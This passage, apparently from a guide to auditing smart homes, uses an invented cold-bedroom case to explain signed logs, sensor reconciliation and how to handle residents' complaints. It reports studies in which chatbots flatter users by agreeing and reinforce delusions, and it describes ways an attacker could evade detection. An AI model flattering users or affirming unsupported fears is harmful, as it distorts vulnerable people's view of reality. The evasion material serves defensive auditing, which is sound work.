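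ONVIF has also begun working with C2PA, which develops a wider standard for recording where digital files come from (Security Today, *ONVIF, C2PA Announce Collaboration to Strengthen Trust in Digital Video*, 2025).

Amazon's Ring offers a more limited check for home cameras. Ring (2026) says that every video downloaded from its cloud since December 2025 carries a digital seal, which breaks if anyone changes the file. An intact seal shows only that the video hasn't changed since it left Ring's cloud. It can't reveal changes made before the download, so it offers little protection if the dispute is with Ring itself.

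A broken seal doesn't prove forgery either, because trimming a second from the clip or uploading it to a site that compresses video is enough to break it. Engadget's *Ring can now verify if a video has been altered* adds that the tool can't identify what somebody edited. Videos with end-to-end encryption, which keeps Ring from viewing them, always come back as "not verified". TechRepublic's *Ring’s New TAKE Encryption Deletes Video Keys Without Giving Up AI Features* reported that this was still the case in August 2026. A household that uses this encryption for privacy therefore can't use the seal to show that its footage is unaltered.

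Even a valid signature made inside the camera has gaps that an auditor needs to know about.

- Anyone can strip the signatures from a file. The player will then report "not signed", as it would for video from a camera that never signed anything.
- The last few seconds of a clip may have no signature, because the recording or export ended before the camera supplied one.
- Somebody could replace the sound without affecting the result, which matters if the dispute is about what a voice said through a doorbell.
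- ONVIF leaves some data that travels with the video unsigned, and acknowledges that it can affect how the picture looks.
- The time comes from the camera, so a wrong clock produces correctly signed video with the wrong time.

ONVIF says in its questions and answers that signing proves the video is unaltered since it left the camera's sensor, but its specification covers only manipulation after the camera transmitted the video. Someone who controlled the camera's software could alter the picture after it left the sensor and before the camera signed it. A signature also can't show that a scene was genuine, since a camera pointed at a television will sign whatever is on the screen. It doesn't verify a written description that an AI model later attaches to the clip, either. ONVIF presents signing as a supplement to the usual records of who has handled a piece of evidence.

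### Entries that were false from the start

A tamper-evident log can show whether an entry was changed, but not whether it was true when recorded. Crosby and Wallach acknowledge that a malicious participant can insert garbage, and that their method only ensures nobody can secretly change it later. If an intruder used the agent's credential, the action will be logged under the agent's name, and an intact root will show only that the entry hasn't changed since. If nobody logged an action, there is no entry to check, and the auditor has to look for evidence of it in physical measurements.

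The operator could also alter an entry before the next summary is sent somewhere outside their control. If the hub sent a summary only at midnight, the landlord would have almost 21 hours to remove an entry from 03:12 without contradicting any summary. Sending summaries every few minutes would shorten that window to minutes and use almost no extra resources.

A failed check can have an innocent cause. A hash depends on every character, so exporting the log with times written as "3:12 AM" instead of "03:12" would change every entry's hash. Restoring the hub from an old backup could remove entries that a summary had covered. Before accusing anyone, the auditor should repeat the check on the original data and ask about updates, backups and automatic deletion.

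### The check in the flat

Suppose the hub in the invented flat signs a summary at 04:00 each night and emails it to everyone who uses the system. The tenant kept the email from the fifth cold night. Her email provider recorded when it arrived, and the landlord can't change that record.

The summary gives the number of entries in the log at the time. The auditor takes that many entries from the start of the current log, rebuilds the tree and gets the same root. The match means that nobody has removed, altered or inserted an entry in that part of the log since 04:00 that night, so the four entries from the earlier cold nights are unchanged, including the agent's credential.

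The entry was already missing at 04:00, so if the hub did record a command at 03:12, someone or something deleted it within 48 minutes. A program could easily have done that, but the landlord would have had to be awake. The auditor can check for an administrator login during that time. If there was none, an unrecorded route to the thermostat or another source of cold becomes a more likely explanation than deletion.

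## Checking the logs against the physical world

The hub's log has no entry for the fifth cold night, and the signed summary shows that nobody has removed one since 04:00. To find out what cooled the room, the auditor has to compare the log with measurements of the room. Reconciliation means matching each logged command to a measured physical change, and each change to a logged command, much as an accountant checks a firm's ledger against its bank statement.

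### Four possible results

| Result | What it suggests | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Logged and observed | The command caused the change | Something else changed the room at about the same time |
| Logged but not observed | The device failed, or the entry is false | The device was already in that state, or the instrument missed the effect |
| Observed but not logged | Someone used a dial or an unrecorded route, or deleted the entry | Weather, a fault, or a person opening a window |
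| Neither logged nor observed | Nothing happened | The log and the instrument both missed it |

A command without a physical effect is often just a fault. Birnbach, Eberz and Martinovic (2019) studied the physical traces that household events leave. In their study, *Peeves*, a motorised window shade acknowledged commands while it was stuck, and a smart radiator valve with a blocked pin heated constantly without registering that it was doing so. They found such mismatches most likely where someone had added smart controls to an ordinary device, as with many radiator valves.

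Users of Samsung's SmartThings platform call changes without a logged command "poltergeists". *HAWatcher* (Fu, Zeng and Du, 2021) collects complaints from the platform's user forum, including ones about lights that came on at midnight and a smart plug that switched itself on at night and overheated a waffle maker. Most of these were probably malfunctions, but an attacker who controls a device can produce the same result by making it carry out a command without reporting to the hub.

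The auditor therefore has to check both that logged commands took effect and that physical changes appear in the log. Checking only the logged commands would miss any change that somebody had kept out of the log.

### How long to wait for a match

For each command, the auditor sets a time window in which the physical effect should appear. The window needs to be long enough to include real effects but short enough to exclude unrelated changes.

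The right length for the time window depends on the device and the instrument. Birnbach and colleagues used software to select a separate window for each pairing of event and sensor. When a door closed, the light in the room changed before the door's contact sensor registered the closing, and the clearest vibration came in the four seconds afterwards. A window may therefore need to start slightly before the logged time. Fu and colleagues used a 60-second window for everything, partly because SmartThings scheduled actions only to the nearest minute.

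Sixty seconds would be far too short for the cold bedroom. Rearranging the cooling curve from the inventory gives the time the room takes to cool by d degrees:

t = −τ × ln(1 − d / (T_start − T_out))

With the same figures as before (τ of 20 hours, 20 °C inside and 4 °C outside), the bedroom cools by 0.1 °C in 7.5 minutes. Ordinary heating varies a room's temperature by a few tenths of a degree, so the auditor should wait for a drop of half a degree, which takes 38 minutes. The radiator stays warm for a while after its valve closes, so an hour is a reasonable window for a thermometer by the bed. Ten minutes should be enough for one clipped to the radiator.

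The shorter window also makes a coincidence less likely. If unrelated drops happen at random at a rate of λ an hour, the chance that at least one falls in a window of W hours is 1 − e^(−λW). Suppose the bedroom loses half a degree six times a day for ordinary reasons, such as someone opening a door. An hour-long window would then contain an unrelated drop 22% of the time, but a ten-minute window only 4%. Repetition helps too, since four matches in a row with the hour-long window would happen by chance about once in 400 tries. That calculation fails if the unrelated drops follow a schedule, for example because a neighbour turns off his heating at three every night.

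*IoTMonitor* (2022), a security system tested on the *Peeves* data, drops an event from its sequence if the confirming sensor readings don't arrive within the window. This is sensible for building a clean model of a home, but an auditor should keep a list of the unmatched events, because they are the ones that need explaining.

### Instruments outside the system

An auditor can't verify a thermostat using only its own readings. The auditor needs instruments that don't use the landlord's hub, account or Wi-Fi, and that store readings in their own memory. In the flat, a recording thermometer, a light meter and a magnetic door sensor would cover most of the actuators, and a plug-in power meter can show when the humidifier ran.

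The thermometer by the bed should sit at about the sleeper's head height, away from the radiator, the window and direct sun. A second one on the radiator shows whether heat was reaching the room. The nearest sensor isn't always the most accurate. Birnbach and colleagues found that vibration sensors on the lock side of a door detected it closing better than some nearer sensors, and that a pressure sensor inside a fridge detected it almost perfectly. The auditor should test each position by operating the actuator and checking that the instrument responds.

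The instrument also has to take readings often enough. If a lamp comes on for 30 seconds at night, a light meter that takes a reading once a minute will miss it half the time. One reading a minute is plenty for room temperature. A door sensor should record the time of every opening and closing, because a door can open and shut between two readings.

Every instrument can register only changes above a certain size. *Discovering IoT Physical Channel Vulnerabilities* (2021) includes this limit in its model of a smart home, where a sensor's reading changes only once the sound, light or temperature passes a set threshold. The auditor should note each instrument's threshold, because "no change" in the record means only that no change was large enough to register.

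Clock errors are easy to deal with. Birnbach and colleagues synchronised all their recorders over the internet. A cheap thermometer can't do this, and if its clock drifts by two seconds a day, it will be about half a minute off after two weeks. The tenant can photograph the thermometer's display beside her phone's clock on the first and last days so that the auditor can correct the times in between.

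The landlord may fairly object that the tenant, who also has a stake in the dispute, could have faked the readings by putting an ice pack on the thermometer. A second thermometer in a different part of the room would make faking harder. So would sending each morning's readings to a friend, for the same reason that a copy of a log's summary should be kept outside the building.

Instruments can also record too much about a tenant's private life. In the *Peeves* experiment, the microphones measured only loudness, and the researchers stored only averages from the thermal cameras so that nobody could reconstruct an image. A thermometer and a light meter reveal much less than a camera would, and they are enough to answer most questions about heating and lamps.

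### Physical traces of events

Birnbach and colleagues tested whether software could use such measurements to tell real events from false reports. They put 48 sensors in an office that four people were using and recorded 2,773 events over two weeks. The events were of 22 types, such as doors opening, lamps going off and the radiator coming on. The researchers used the first part of the data to train the software to recognize how each type of event affected the sensors. They then used the rest to test whether it could tell real events from moments when nothing had happened, which stood in for false reports.

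For 12 of the 22 types, the software caught at least 99.9% of false reports without rejecting any real events. The study's summary gives 15, but in its detailed results, three of those are between 99.6% and 99.8%. Results for the other types varied widely, as this selection shows. The equal error rate is the error rate when the software is set to accept false reports as often as it rejects real events.

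| Event | Real events tested | Equal error rate | Real events rejected when catching 99.9% of false reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door closed | 177 | 0% | 0 |
| Light on | 25 | 0.02% | 0 |
| Radiator on | 19 | 0.97% | 1 |
| Window opened | 24 | 4.01% | 1 |
| Window shade down | 32 | 12.04% | 4 |
| Window closed | 24 | 15.24% | 8 |
| Radiator off | 21 | 49.41% | 21 |

The worst result was for the radiator going off, the event that matters most in the cold bedroom. The equal error rate was 49%, about as good as tossing a coin. This is probably because a radiator cools gradually, whereas the software compared the readings around each event with those from just before it. A thermal camera was the most informative sensor for the radiator coming on, but of little use for it going off. An auditor has an easier task than the software because they can look back over a whole night of readings instead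 of deciding at once.

The study also covered only half of reconciliation. The software checked events that devices reported, and the researchers left unreported events for later work. Running the same software continuously to find unreported events would produce many more false detections. At a detection rate of 99.9%, one check in a thousand would register an event when nothing had happened. With one check a second, that is about 86 false detections a day for each type of event, though many would probably come in clusters. A follow-up article, *Haunted house*, uses the same kind of office set-up and covers suppressed events as well as faked ones.

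### Broken relationships between devices

Fu and colleagues looked for contradictions among the devices' own reports. Their software learns relationships that normally hold in a home, such as a plug being on whenever the appliance connected to it draws a lot of power. If the plug reports that it is off while its power meter shows a high reading, the software raises an alarm.

It gets these relationships from the home's automation rules and from likely links between devices in the same room, which it proposes and then tests against past events. In the largest home, it started with 2,398 possible relationships, checked them against 22,655 events, and kept 130. One was that a particular light sensor gave a high reading only when a particular lamp was on, because there was no other light nearby.

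The researchers installed 54 devices in four homes, collected three weeks of normal data in each and tested the software for a fourth. They introduced 62 kinds of anomaly, including faults and attacks. The software found 94.12% of the anomalies, and 97.83% of its alarms were correct. The share of false alarms would be higher in a home with fewer real anomalies.

The results apply only loosely to the flat. For safety, the researchers didn't interfere with heaters. Their software also reduces every numerical reading to "high" or "low", a weakness it shares with Babun and colleagues' method. The method also assumes that nobody has compromised the platform, because the evidence reaches the software through it. It can expose a single device that sends false reports, but not a hub that alters all the reports consistently. Checking the readings against a separate thermometer doesn't depend on that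 assumption.

### Network traffic

If the instruments don't clearly show whether a device received a command, the home's network traffic may help. Encryption hides a message's contents but not its length, direction or time. Trimananda, Varmarken and colleagues (2020), in *Packet-Level Signatures for Smart Home Devices*, found that these details are often enough to identify a command. When a TP-Link smart plug switched on, it sent its maker's server a packet of 556 bytes and received one of 1,293 bytes. When it switched off, the packets were 557 and 1,294 bytes.

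To find such a signature, the researchers' software operated a device 100 times, usually 50 times on and 50 times off, and looked for packet lengths that consistently followed each action. It found signatures for 18 of 19 devices, including plugs, lamps, locks, an alarm and two thermostats. The exception was a light bulb that received its commands without sending the usual kind of reply.

The researchers then tested the signatures in a laboratory home with other devices connected and two phones and a laptop streaming or browsing. The software detected about 97% of events on average and made about one false detection for every 400 events. The researchers also searched more than 440 million packets that other researchers had recorded in homes and offices, and found about one false match for every 40 million packets.

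An auditor could copy this method by buying the same model of device and operating it repeatedly. But someone must already be recording the network traffic when the disputed command arrives, because a home router doesn't normally keep old packets. A signature also shows only that a command reached the device. For three devices, the researchers compared commands from a phone at home, a phone elsewhere and IFTTT, a service that links apps and devices. Most of the signatures were the same or very similar, so the traffic would look much alike whether the landlord or his agent had sent the command.

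Thermostats are also a weak point here. In the main experiment, the signatures for both thermostats came from traffic between the phone and the maker's server. That traffic would not appear on the tenant's network if the landlord used his phone at his own house. The signatures also covered only the fan and the heating and cooling mode, not the target temperature. However, the researchers found signatures in the devices' own traffic for 9 of the 13 devices they could operate through IFTTT, so remote commands can leave traces in the home. The auditor would have to test the tenant's model of thermostat to find out whether remote commands to it leave such traces.

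*IoTGaze* (2020), a prototype for SmartThings, automates a related check. It compares a home's wireless traffic with the traffic its apps should produce, and reports any mismatch.

### Recent results, and ordinary homes

If the landlord controls the router, the auditor may have to record Wi-Fi signals from the air instead. *WiFinger* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 31 kinds of device event. Even the best receiver in the study missed 15–20% of data packets, a serious problem for methods that look for exact sequences, so the software searched for partial matches. It detected 85% of events on average with almost no false detections, while two earlier methods detected 49% and 46%.

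A match from such software is good evidence that a command arrived, but the absence of a match is much weaker evidence that none did. If the software has an independent 85% chance of detecting each command, it would miss at least one of four commands 48% of the time.

Li and colleagues also found that tests of earlier methods often overstated how well they worked. Many tests used short recordings cut around each event, but an auditor has hours of continuous traffic and doesn't know where the events are. In the *WiFinger* comparison, one earlier method did much worse on continuous traffic from a Google speaker than on the short recordings.

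*SmartBench* (2026), a set of tests for language models in smart homes, includes cases in which a device's displayed status conflicts with other measurements. In *AIRLOCK* (2026), Zhan, Forough and colleagues studied a physical smart home run by AI agents and matched all 1,870 recorded lamp changes to a logged command. However, the agents weren't trying to evade the system, and the home-automation software, not an outside sensor, recorded the changes.

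Probably none of these rates would hold in an ordinary family home. The *Peeves* data came from one office, and Trimananda and colleagues triggered events on one device at a time. Fu and colleagues came closest by studying four occupied homes, but each had only one or two residents, all students, and four weeks is too short to include a change of season. Pets, visitors, new furniture and software updates could change what a normal event looks like. An auditor should use the published rates as a guide to which events are easy to verify, and measure the error rate again in the home under investigation, which for the bedroom lamp would take twenty trial commands and less than an hour.

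### What defeats reconciliation

The method fails if someone controls both the log and the sensors used to check it. Birnbach and colleagues assume that these sensors can be trusted. If the landlord supplied the thermometer and it sends its readings to his account, a match between those readings and his log is very weak evidence that the log is accurate.

Reading the sensors can be almost as useful to an attacker as altering them. *Peeves* considered an attacker who could see live readings and waited for a moment when a false report would look real. With the software set to catch 99% of randomly timed false reports, this attacker could fake a fridge closing 56% of the time, after a typical wait of about eight minutes. Most other events were far harder to fake because their physical traces appear only afterwards, so the attacker can't use them to time a false report. The tenant's instruments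 should still store their readings without sharing them until the auditor collects them.

Slow changes are harder to detect. In the first minute after the heating stops, the tenant's bedroom cools by little more than a hundredth of a degree, which most thermometers can't show. Software that compares current readings with recent ones may never find anything unusual. Someone could exploit this by lowering the thermostat's target by half a degree every third night, which would make the room 2 °C colder after 12 nights without a large drop on any night. To catch this, the auditor needs readings from before the interference began and must allow for the weather.

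Instruments can't detect some of the system's actions. If a dashboard shows 20 °C in a cold room, a thermometer will record the cold but not the false reading. A sound-level meter can show that the speaker made a noise at three in the morning, but not that it gave the tenant a false warning about a prowler. To check for false messages, the auditor needs screenshots or recordings of what the system told her. A light meter also won't detect a draught, and an instrument in the bedroom won't register what happens in the hall, so the auditor should go back to the inventory and mark each actuator that no instrument covers.

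### The fifth night

Suppose the tenant bought a recording thermometer with three probes after the second cold night. She put one probe by the bed, one on the bedroom radiator and one on the hall radiator. The thermometer takes a reading every minute and has no connection to the hub. Its clock was 20 seconds slow when the auditor checked it. The bedroom thermostat controls only the bedroom radiator. The hall radiator has a manual valve and normally stays warm all night.

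On the third and fourth cold nights, the bedroom radiator began to cool within three minutes of the logged command at 03:12, while the hall radiator stayed warm. By about 04:00, the air by the bed had cooled half a degree. These readings match the log in both timing and size. The auditor has no temperature readings for the first two nights, only the log.

On the fifth night, both radiators began to cool at 03:26. A command to the bedroom thermostat could not have cooled the hall radiator, and the thermostat was still set to 20 °C in the morning. The boiler heats both radiators, and its own display shows an ignition fault at 03:25. The boiler isn't one of the twelve connected devices, so neither the landlord nor his agent could have switched it off through the hub.

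A boiler failure therefore caused the cooling on the fifth night, and the log has no entry for it because nobody sent a command. The tenant woke up in a cold room, as she had on the other four nights, and reasonably assumed the same cause. The auditor can drop the suspicion that the landlord deleted an entry. The auditor should also correct the pattern under investigation, since the agent turned the heating down on four nights out of fourteen, not five.

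## Investigating a resident's complaint

The cold bedroom had two unrelated causes, although the tenant reasonably reported it as one problem. An auditor trying only to prove her right, or only to prove her wrong, could easily have missed one. Working in a fixed order makes that mistake less likely.

1. Assess whether an investigation could put the resident in danger.
2. Preserve the records before changing any settings.
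3. List the ordinary causes as well as the sinister ones.
4. Write down what each cause predicts.
5. Collect the data.
6. Decide, and state how certain the decision is.

### Checking that it is safe to start

The auditor first asks whom the resident suspects, whether that person has ever threatened or hurt her, and what they would notice if she started investigating. If the suspect might be able to read her messages, she should make contact from a device the suspect has never handled, if she can. Engel, Ristenpart and Dell, who studied 24 remote consultations with abuse survivors during the pandemic, point out that a survivor may have to use a compromised device to reach help.

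If the resident gets headaches, dizziness or confusion at home, the auditor should rule out carbon monoxide straight away, because a faulty boiler can cause all three even if nobody has tampered with anything.

Removing an abuser's access can alert them because their app stops working, a camera goes offline, or they get an email about the password change. Jennifer Becker, a lawyer at the American women's rights group Legal Momentum, has warned that an abuser who sees that a device is disabled may become more violent. Domestic violence organisations therefore advise survivors to plan for escalation before cutting off remote control.

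Ordinary security advice assumes that the intruder is a stranger, so it can be harmful here. *When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe* (Tabassum, Dandekar and colleagues, 2026) examined the answers people would find online to 2,797 questions from posts on a Reddit forum about stalking. In the sample checked by hand for accuracy, 17.3% of web pages, 13.3% of Reddit threads and 19.6% of chatbot answers contained damaging guidance. The questions mostly concerned phones, accounts and social media, so the rates for thermostats and locks could differ.

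Access can sometimes be removed quietly. The Cyber Helpline's *Tech-Facilitated Abuse* (2025) describes a woman it calls Aisha, who had left an abusive partner but kept noticing intrusions. The helpline's staff first mapped her home devices with her and found that her former partner could still reach an old cloud backup and several smart devices. They then helped her reset the access without alerting him.

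The tenant has no reason to think her landlord is violent, but he could still retaliate by ending the tenancy, so the auditor can begin with steps the landlord won't see, such as photographing the settings and putting a thermometer by the bed.

### Preserving the records

Before anyone resets, updates or unplugs a device, the resident or auditor should photograph its settings, stored rules and list of people with access, then export whatever logs they can. They should keep the copies outside any account the suspect can open. If the resident has to cut off access immediately for her own safety, she should do so even if it destroys evidence.

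The resident can also keep a diary of the date and time, what she observed, what the app displayed and who was there, with her suspicions in a separate column. The diary should include uneventful nights too, because without them there is nothing to compare the bad nights with.

### Ordinary causes, including devices that misfire

Nobody seems to have published a general rate at which home devices malfunction without interference, though researchers have described many ways it happens. *Helion* (2019) ran fewer than ten realistic scenarios on Samsung's SmartThings platform and found that the platform sometimes failed to carry out commands, including one to lock a door, with no obvious pattern. Routines deleted in the phone app also kept running in the background. Users had already reported both faults on the platform's forum.

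Wireless range also causes problems. *Learning about End-User Development for Smart Homes* (2015) reports that smart plugs too far from their receiver appeared and disappeared unpredictably while the researchers were living with their own system. A lamp controlled by two programs could also behave erratically if both ran at once. Both studies are old and neither reports how often these faults occur, so they are useful mainly as a list of things to check.

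A cloud outage can also change conditions in a home. On 20 October 2025, an outage at Amazon's cloud service reportedly left some Eight Sleep smart beds stuck at their previous settings, and some users said their beds overheated, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1243*. OPB's *Amazon cloud computing outage disrupts Snapchat, Ring and many other online services* (2025) put the first signs of trouble at about 3:11 a.m. on the US east coast. Someone who woke up hot at that hour might well have suspected that a person was responsible. But users of Ring doorbells and Alexa speakers also reported problems, and an outage that affects many homes is easy to look up.

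Since no general rate exists, the auditor has to measure one in the home. If a lamp responds correctly to 100 test commands in a row, its true failure rate is probably below 3%, because a rate of 3% would produce at least one failure in 100 tries about 95% of the time. By the same rule, if a device makes no uncommanded changes in 30 nights, it probably makes them on fewer than one night in ten. That estimate is too imprecise to rule out an occasional fault.

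### Writing down the predictions

For the cold bedroom, the auditor could have written this table on the first day.

| Possible cause | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Boiler fault | Radiators in other rooms cool too | Only the bedroom radiator cools |
| Open window | The air cools while the radiator stays warm | The radiator cools first |
| Forgotten schedule | The same weekdays each week | Irregular nights |
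| Cloud outage | Other customers report trouble at that time | Only this flat has a problem |
| Agent mistakes stillness for absence | The target drops after an hour without movement, even when she is away | The target drops despite movement |
| Someone is targeting the tenant | The target drops only when she is at home | It also drops when she is away |

Without predictions, almost any result can seem to support what someone already believes. If the heating works for a week, the tenant might conclude that the landlord has found out about the audit, and the landlord might conclude that the tenant imagined the problem. They should agree beforehand on how many nights without a fault would count against each explanation.

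### What one alert is worth

Suppose that one home in 1,000 has covert interference, and that a monitoring program flags 95% of affected homes and 5% of unaffected ones. In a city of 100,000 homes, 100 are affected and the program flags 95 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 unaffected homes. Of the 5,090 flagged homes, 95, or about 1.9%, are affected.

A second test helps a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. With the same error rates, it would flag about 90 of the 95 affected homes and about 250 of the 4,995 unaffected ones, so about 27% of the homes that failed both tests would be affected. The general rule uses odds, meaning the number of affected homes for each unaffected one:

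odds after a flag = odds before × (share of affected homes flagged ÷ share of unaffected homes flagged)

Here each independent flag multiplies the odds by 0.95 ÷ 0.05, or 19. A third flag would raise the probability to about 87%.

Two tests can easily share a cause of false alarms. If brief power cuts caused half of the first program's false alarms and also set off the second test, only about 3% of homes that failed both would be affected. Running the same program twice would tell an investigator even less. A thermometer that doesn't use the network is a better second test for a program that watches network traffic.

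The share of affected homes is probably higher among homes whose residents complain than in the whole city, because those residents have already noticed something and may know someone with a motive. Nobody knows how much higher, but the auditor can show how the conclusion changes with the share assumed.

| Share affected before the test | After one flag | After two independent flags | After one clear result |
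|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.9% | 27% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 100 | 16% | 78% | 0.05% |
| 1 in 10 | 68% | 98% | 0.6% |

Alerts from the manufacturers can be wrong too. In 2025, many Ring customers found unfamiliar devices on the list of those with access to their accounts, all apparently logged in on 28 May. According to Android Authority, Ring said that an update had put the wrong date on old logins and replaced some device names. Some users insisted that the devices had never been theirs. An auditor shouldn't ignore an unknown device on such a list, because an abuse survivor once found her partner's phone on one. But the auditor should look for a second sign of access before naming anyone.

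### Searching until something turns up

The flat has ten actuators and the complaint covers fourteen nights, which gives 140 combinations of actuator and night. If each has an independent 1% chance of an innocent oddity, there is a 76% chance of at least one (1 − 0.99¹⁴⁰ ≈ 0.76). An auditor who checks all 140 and reports only the strangest will therefore usually have something to report, even if the system manipulated nothing.

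The same thing happens with explanations. Suppose the auditor checks whether the cold nights match rent days, the landlord's visits, rain, arguments with a neighbour and sixteen other things, and accepts any match that chance would produce only 5% of the time. If the twenty checks are independent, at least one will match by chance in 64% of such searches. One remedy is to divide the 5% by twenty and accept only matches that chance would produce at most 0.25% of the time. A simpler one is to look for a pattern in the first week's data and test it on the second week's.

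The tenant added the boiler failure to her complaint in much this way. She had already noticed a pattern, so another cold night seemed to confirm it.

### Beliefs about control through technology

Some people are convinced that somebody is watching or controlling them through technology when nobody is. Psychiatrists have described such beliefs for two centuries, and the themes of surveillance and control have stayed much the same as technology has changed. The review *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age* (Bokhari, Osman and colleagues, 2026) begins with the 1810 case of James Tilly Matthews, who believed that an "air loom" was controlling him with magnetically charged gases. Delusions of influence and control became more common in Slovenian psychiatric records after radio and television arrived.

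In the largest recent group of patients that Bokhari and colleagues review, 104 of the 201 people with delusions (52%) had delusions involving technology. Everyone in the group was already receiving treatment for psychosis at one American centre, so the figure can't be used to estimate how many people who complain to an auditor about their devices, or about a cold bedroom, are delusional.

Small glitches can set these beliefs off. Patients in that group became frightened when a router reset, an app's logo changed or messages disappeared on schedule, particularly if they had little experience with technology. *Ever-present threats from information technology* (2014) also found that almost all the published cases involved people who were relatively unfamiliar with the technology. An auditor who explains why a router restarts at night may therefore help, although nobody has tested this as a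 treatment.

Bokhari and colleagues advise clinicians to consider how fixed a belief is, how much it preoccupies the person, and how far it disrupts their life. Plausibility is a poor guide, because devices can now do things that would have seemed bizarre ten years ago. A clinician who doesn't understand the technology could treat a legitimate worry as an illness. An auditor can help by establishing what the devices could do and what they did, but isn't qualified to diagnose anyone. Even a diagnosis of psychosis wouldn't settle the complaint, because the person could also have an abusive former partner who knows the system's password.

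### Chatbots that agree

A resident may well discuss her suspicions with a chatbot. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real chatbot use, found that when conversations risked distorting a user's view of reality, the most common mechanism was the chatbot flattering the user by agreeing, and the most common subject was what other people were thinking. A tenant who asks whether her landlord wants her gone is asking about his thoughts, which the chatbot has no way of knowing.

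Hospital records include cases where this seems to have made people ill or more ill. Aarhus University's *New research* describes a search of the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in Denmark. The search found 38 patients whom chatbot use appeared to have harmed, most often by worsening their delusions. In *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center identified 28 such patients, 61% of them in their first episode of psychosis. The chatbot had most often amplified ideas the patient already had.

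*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties whose chatbot appeared to support his delusions and contradict medical advice. Drugs had also played a part, as the title indicates. Cases like these can't show how often chatbots cause harm, or even that a chatbot was the cause in a particular case. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of patients' use of language models, stresses that "AI-associated psychosis" is not an established diagnosis. Both hospital searches could have missed patients whose doctors never asked about chatbots.

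In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent the same 30 messages, one for each day, to 15 language models. The messages came from an invented man, stressed and short of sleep, who grew increasingly suspicious of technology. Four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, never treated his messages as a sign of a mental health problem. Three Claude 4.5 models did so within six days and repeatedly told him to step away from the chatbot. Two versions of GPT-5.1 also recognised the problem but never suggested that he take a break from the chatbot.

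Quickly recognizing signs of illness isn't always an advantage. The man in the script was written as ill, but a woman whose former partner really was controlling her heating might begin with similar messages. A chatbot that treated her suspicion as a symptom on the third day would make the same mistake as a police officer who dismissed her complaint.

Newer models may reinforce delusions less often. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) replayed parts of real conversations from 18 people who had suffered psychological harm, and used another model to judge the new replies. The rate of behaviours linked to delusions, such as endorsing them, was about 50% for GPT-4o and 15.6% for GPT-5.4. The researchers selected harmful conversations, so rates in ordinary use should be much lower. Longer conversations made GPT-5.4 worse, which is a concern for someone who returns to the same chat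 every night.

The auditor should ask the resident, without criticizing her, whether she has discussed the problem with a chatbot. If the chatbot agreed with her, that isn't independent evidence, because its replies were based only on her account. Her messages may still be useful as a dated record of what she noticed.

### Two serious errors

An auditor can't safely dismiss or confirm a complaint by default. If the auditor dismisses a resident who is being abused, the abuse continues and she is less likely to ask for help again. Confirming a belief that the evidence doesn't support may leave a resident afraid of her own home and expose an innocent person to an accusation.

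Volunteers at technology-abuse clinics, where security specialists help survivors check their devices and accounts, face this problem regularly. Ramjit, Dolci and colleagues (2024) interviewed 11 of them at three American clinics and analysed transcripts of 18 sessions for *Navigating Traumatic Stress Reactions During Computer Security Interventions*. The volunteers' training emphasised validation, or affirming that a client's feelings and experiences are worth taking seriously. Several worried that this could feed fears they had found no technical evidence to support. They also lacked the tools to rule out the most sophisticated attacks.

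The mental health clinicians on the research team recommended validating a client's experience without endorsing the client's explanation for it. For example, a volunteer can acknowledge how hard it is to have no phone without agreeing that somebody has hacked it. The volunteer can then offer another explanation, show how they reached it, and suggest how the client could test it later. It may also help to explain that abusers often exaggerate their technical skill to frighten people. The advice draws on long experience with survivors, not on a trial comparing it with other approaches.

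Testing a belief with the person who holds it can work even when the belief is a delusion. Bokhari and colleagues describe a clinician and a patient who went online to check predictions based on the patient's fears about the internet, and the predictions did not come true. The auditor's table of predictions works in a similar way, and a resident who helped write it may find the result easier to accept.

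### Reporting an inconclusive result

Many investigations will end without finding a clear cause. In those cases, a good report lists what the auditor checked, what those checks could have detected, what remains unchecked, and what new evidence would reopen the question. If the report says only "we found nothing," the landlord may conclude that nothing happened, and the tenant may feel accused of imagining it.

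For example, the auditor might write that no logged command changed the heating in fourteen nights, that the thermometer would have recorded any drop of half a degree, and that nobody tested the speaker. The resident then knows that the heating is unlikely to be the cause and that the speaker has not been ruled out. She can keep the thermometer, and she and the auditor can agree on what would justify another visit.

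The auditor also needs a way to decide when to stop. Some of the clinics' clients returned after two or three months with the same concerns. The clinicians working with Ramjit and colleagues suggested continuing only while the consultant can still diagnose problems or identify a limited set of useful tasks. This is fairer than stopping because a story sounds implausible, and easier for the client to accept if the consultant explained the limits at the start.

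### Police, advocates and clinicians

If the suspect is a partner, former partner or relative, investigators should involve an advocate early, preferably before anyone changes a setting. Advocates can plan for retaliation, which a security specialist usually can't. A housing adviser would be more helpful to a tenant in dispute with a landlord.

The police are the right choice when someone is in immediate danger, has received threats, or is locked in. In less urgent cases, the resident should normally decide whether to call them, since a police visit will alert the suspect. She may also need the police when only they can obtain a record, such as the name behind an unknown login.

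A clinician can help with lost sleep, anxiety or a belief that keeps spreading to new devices and people regardless of test results. The auditor should raise this carefully. Clinicians in the study by Ramjit and colleagues warned that unsolicited advice to see a therapist can be inappropriate or offensive, and suggested passing the client's own concerns to the social worker who had referred her. The auditor can ask the resident how she is sleeping and whether she would like support, and should make clear that the technical investigation doesn't depend on her answer. If she talks about killing herself or hurting someone, she needs urgent help, regardless of what is in the logs.

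### The verdict in the flat

The landlord agreed to let the agent's provider release its records. The records indicate that the agent wrongly took a lack of movement to mean that the room was empty. The landlord had told it to save energy by heating only the rooms in use, and on the four nights when it lowered the target temperature, the motion sensor had detected nothing for an hour. On the other ten nights, including the night the boiler failed, the sensor had detected movement and the agent left the heating alone.

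To test this, the auditor asked the tenant to spend two nights at her sister's, and the agent lowered the target temperature both nights. The auditor then gave the same version of the agent a spare thermostat and the same instruction. It lowered the target in all ten runs without movement and in none of the ten runs with movement.

The auditor has no reason to suggest that the agent had an aim of its own. The landlord's instruction and the sensor readings are enough to explain what it did, and the material it had read did not mention the tenant. These facts don't rule out such an aim.

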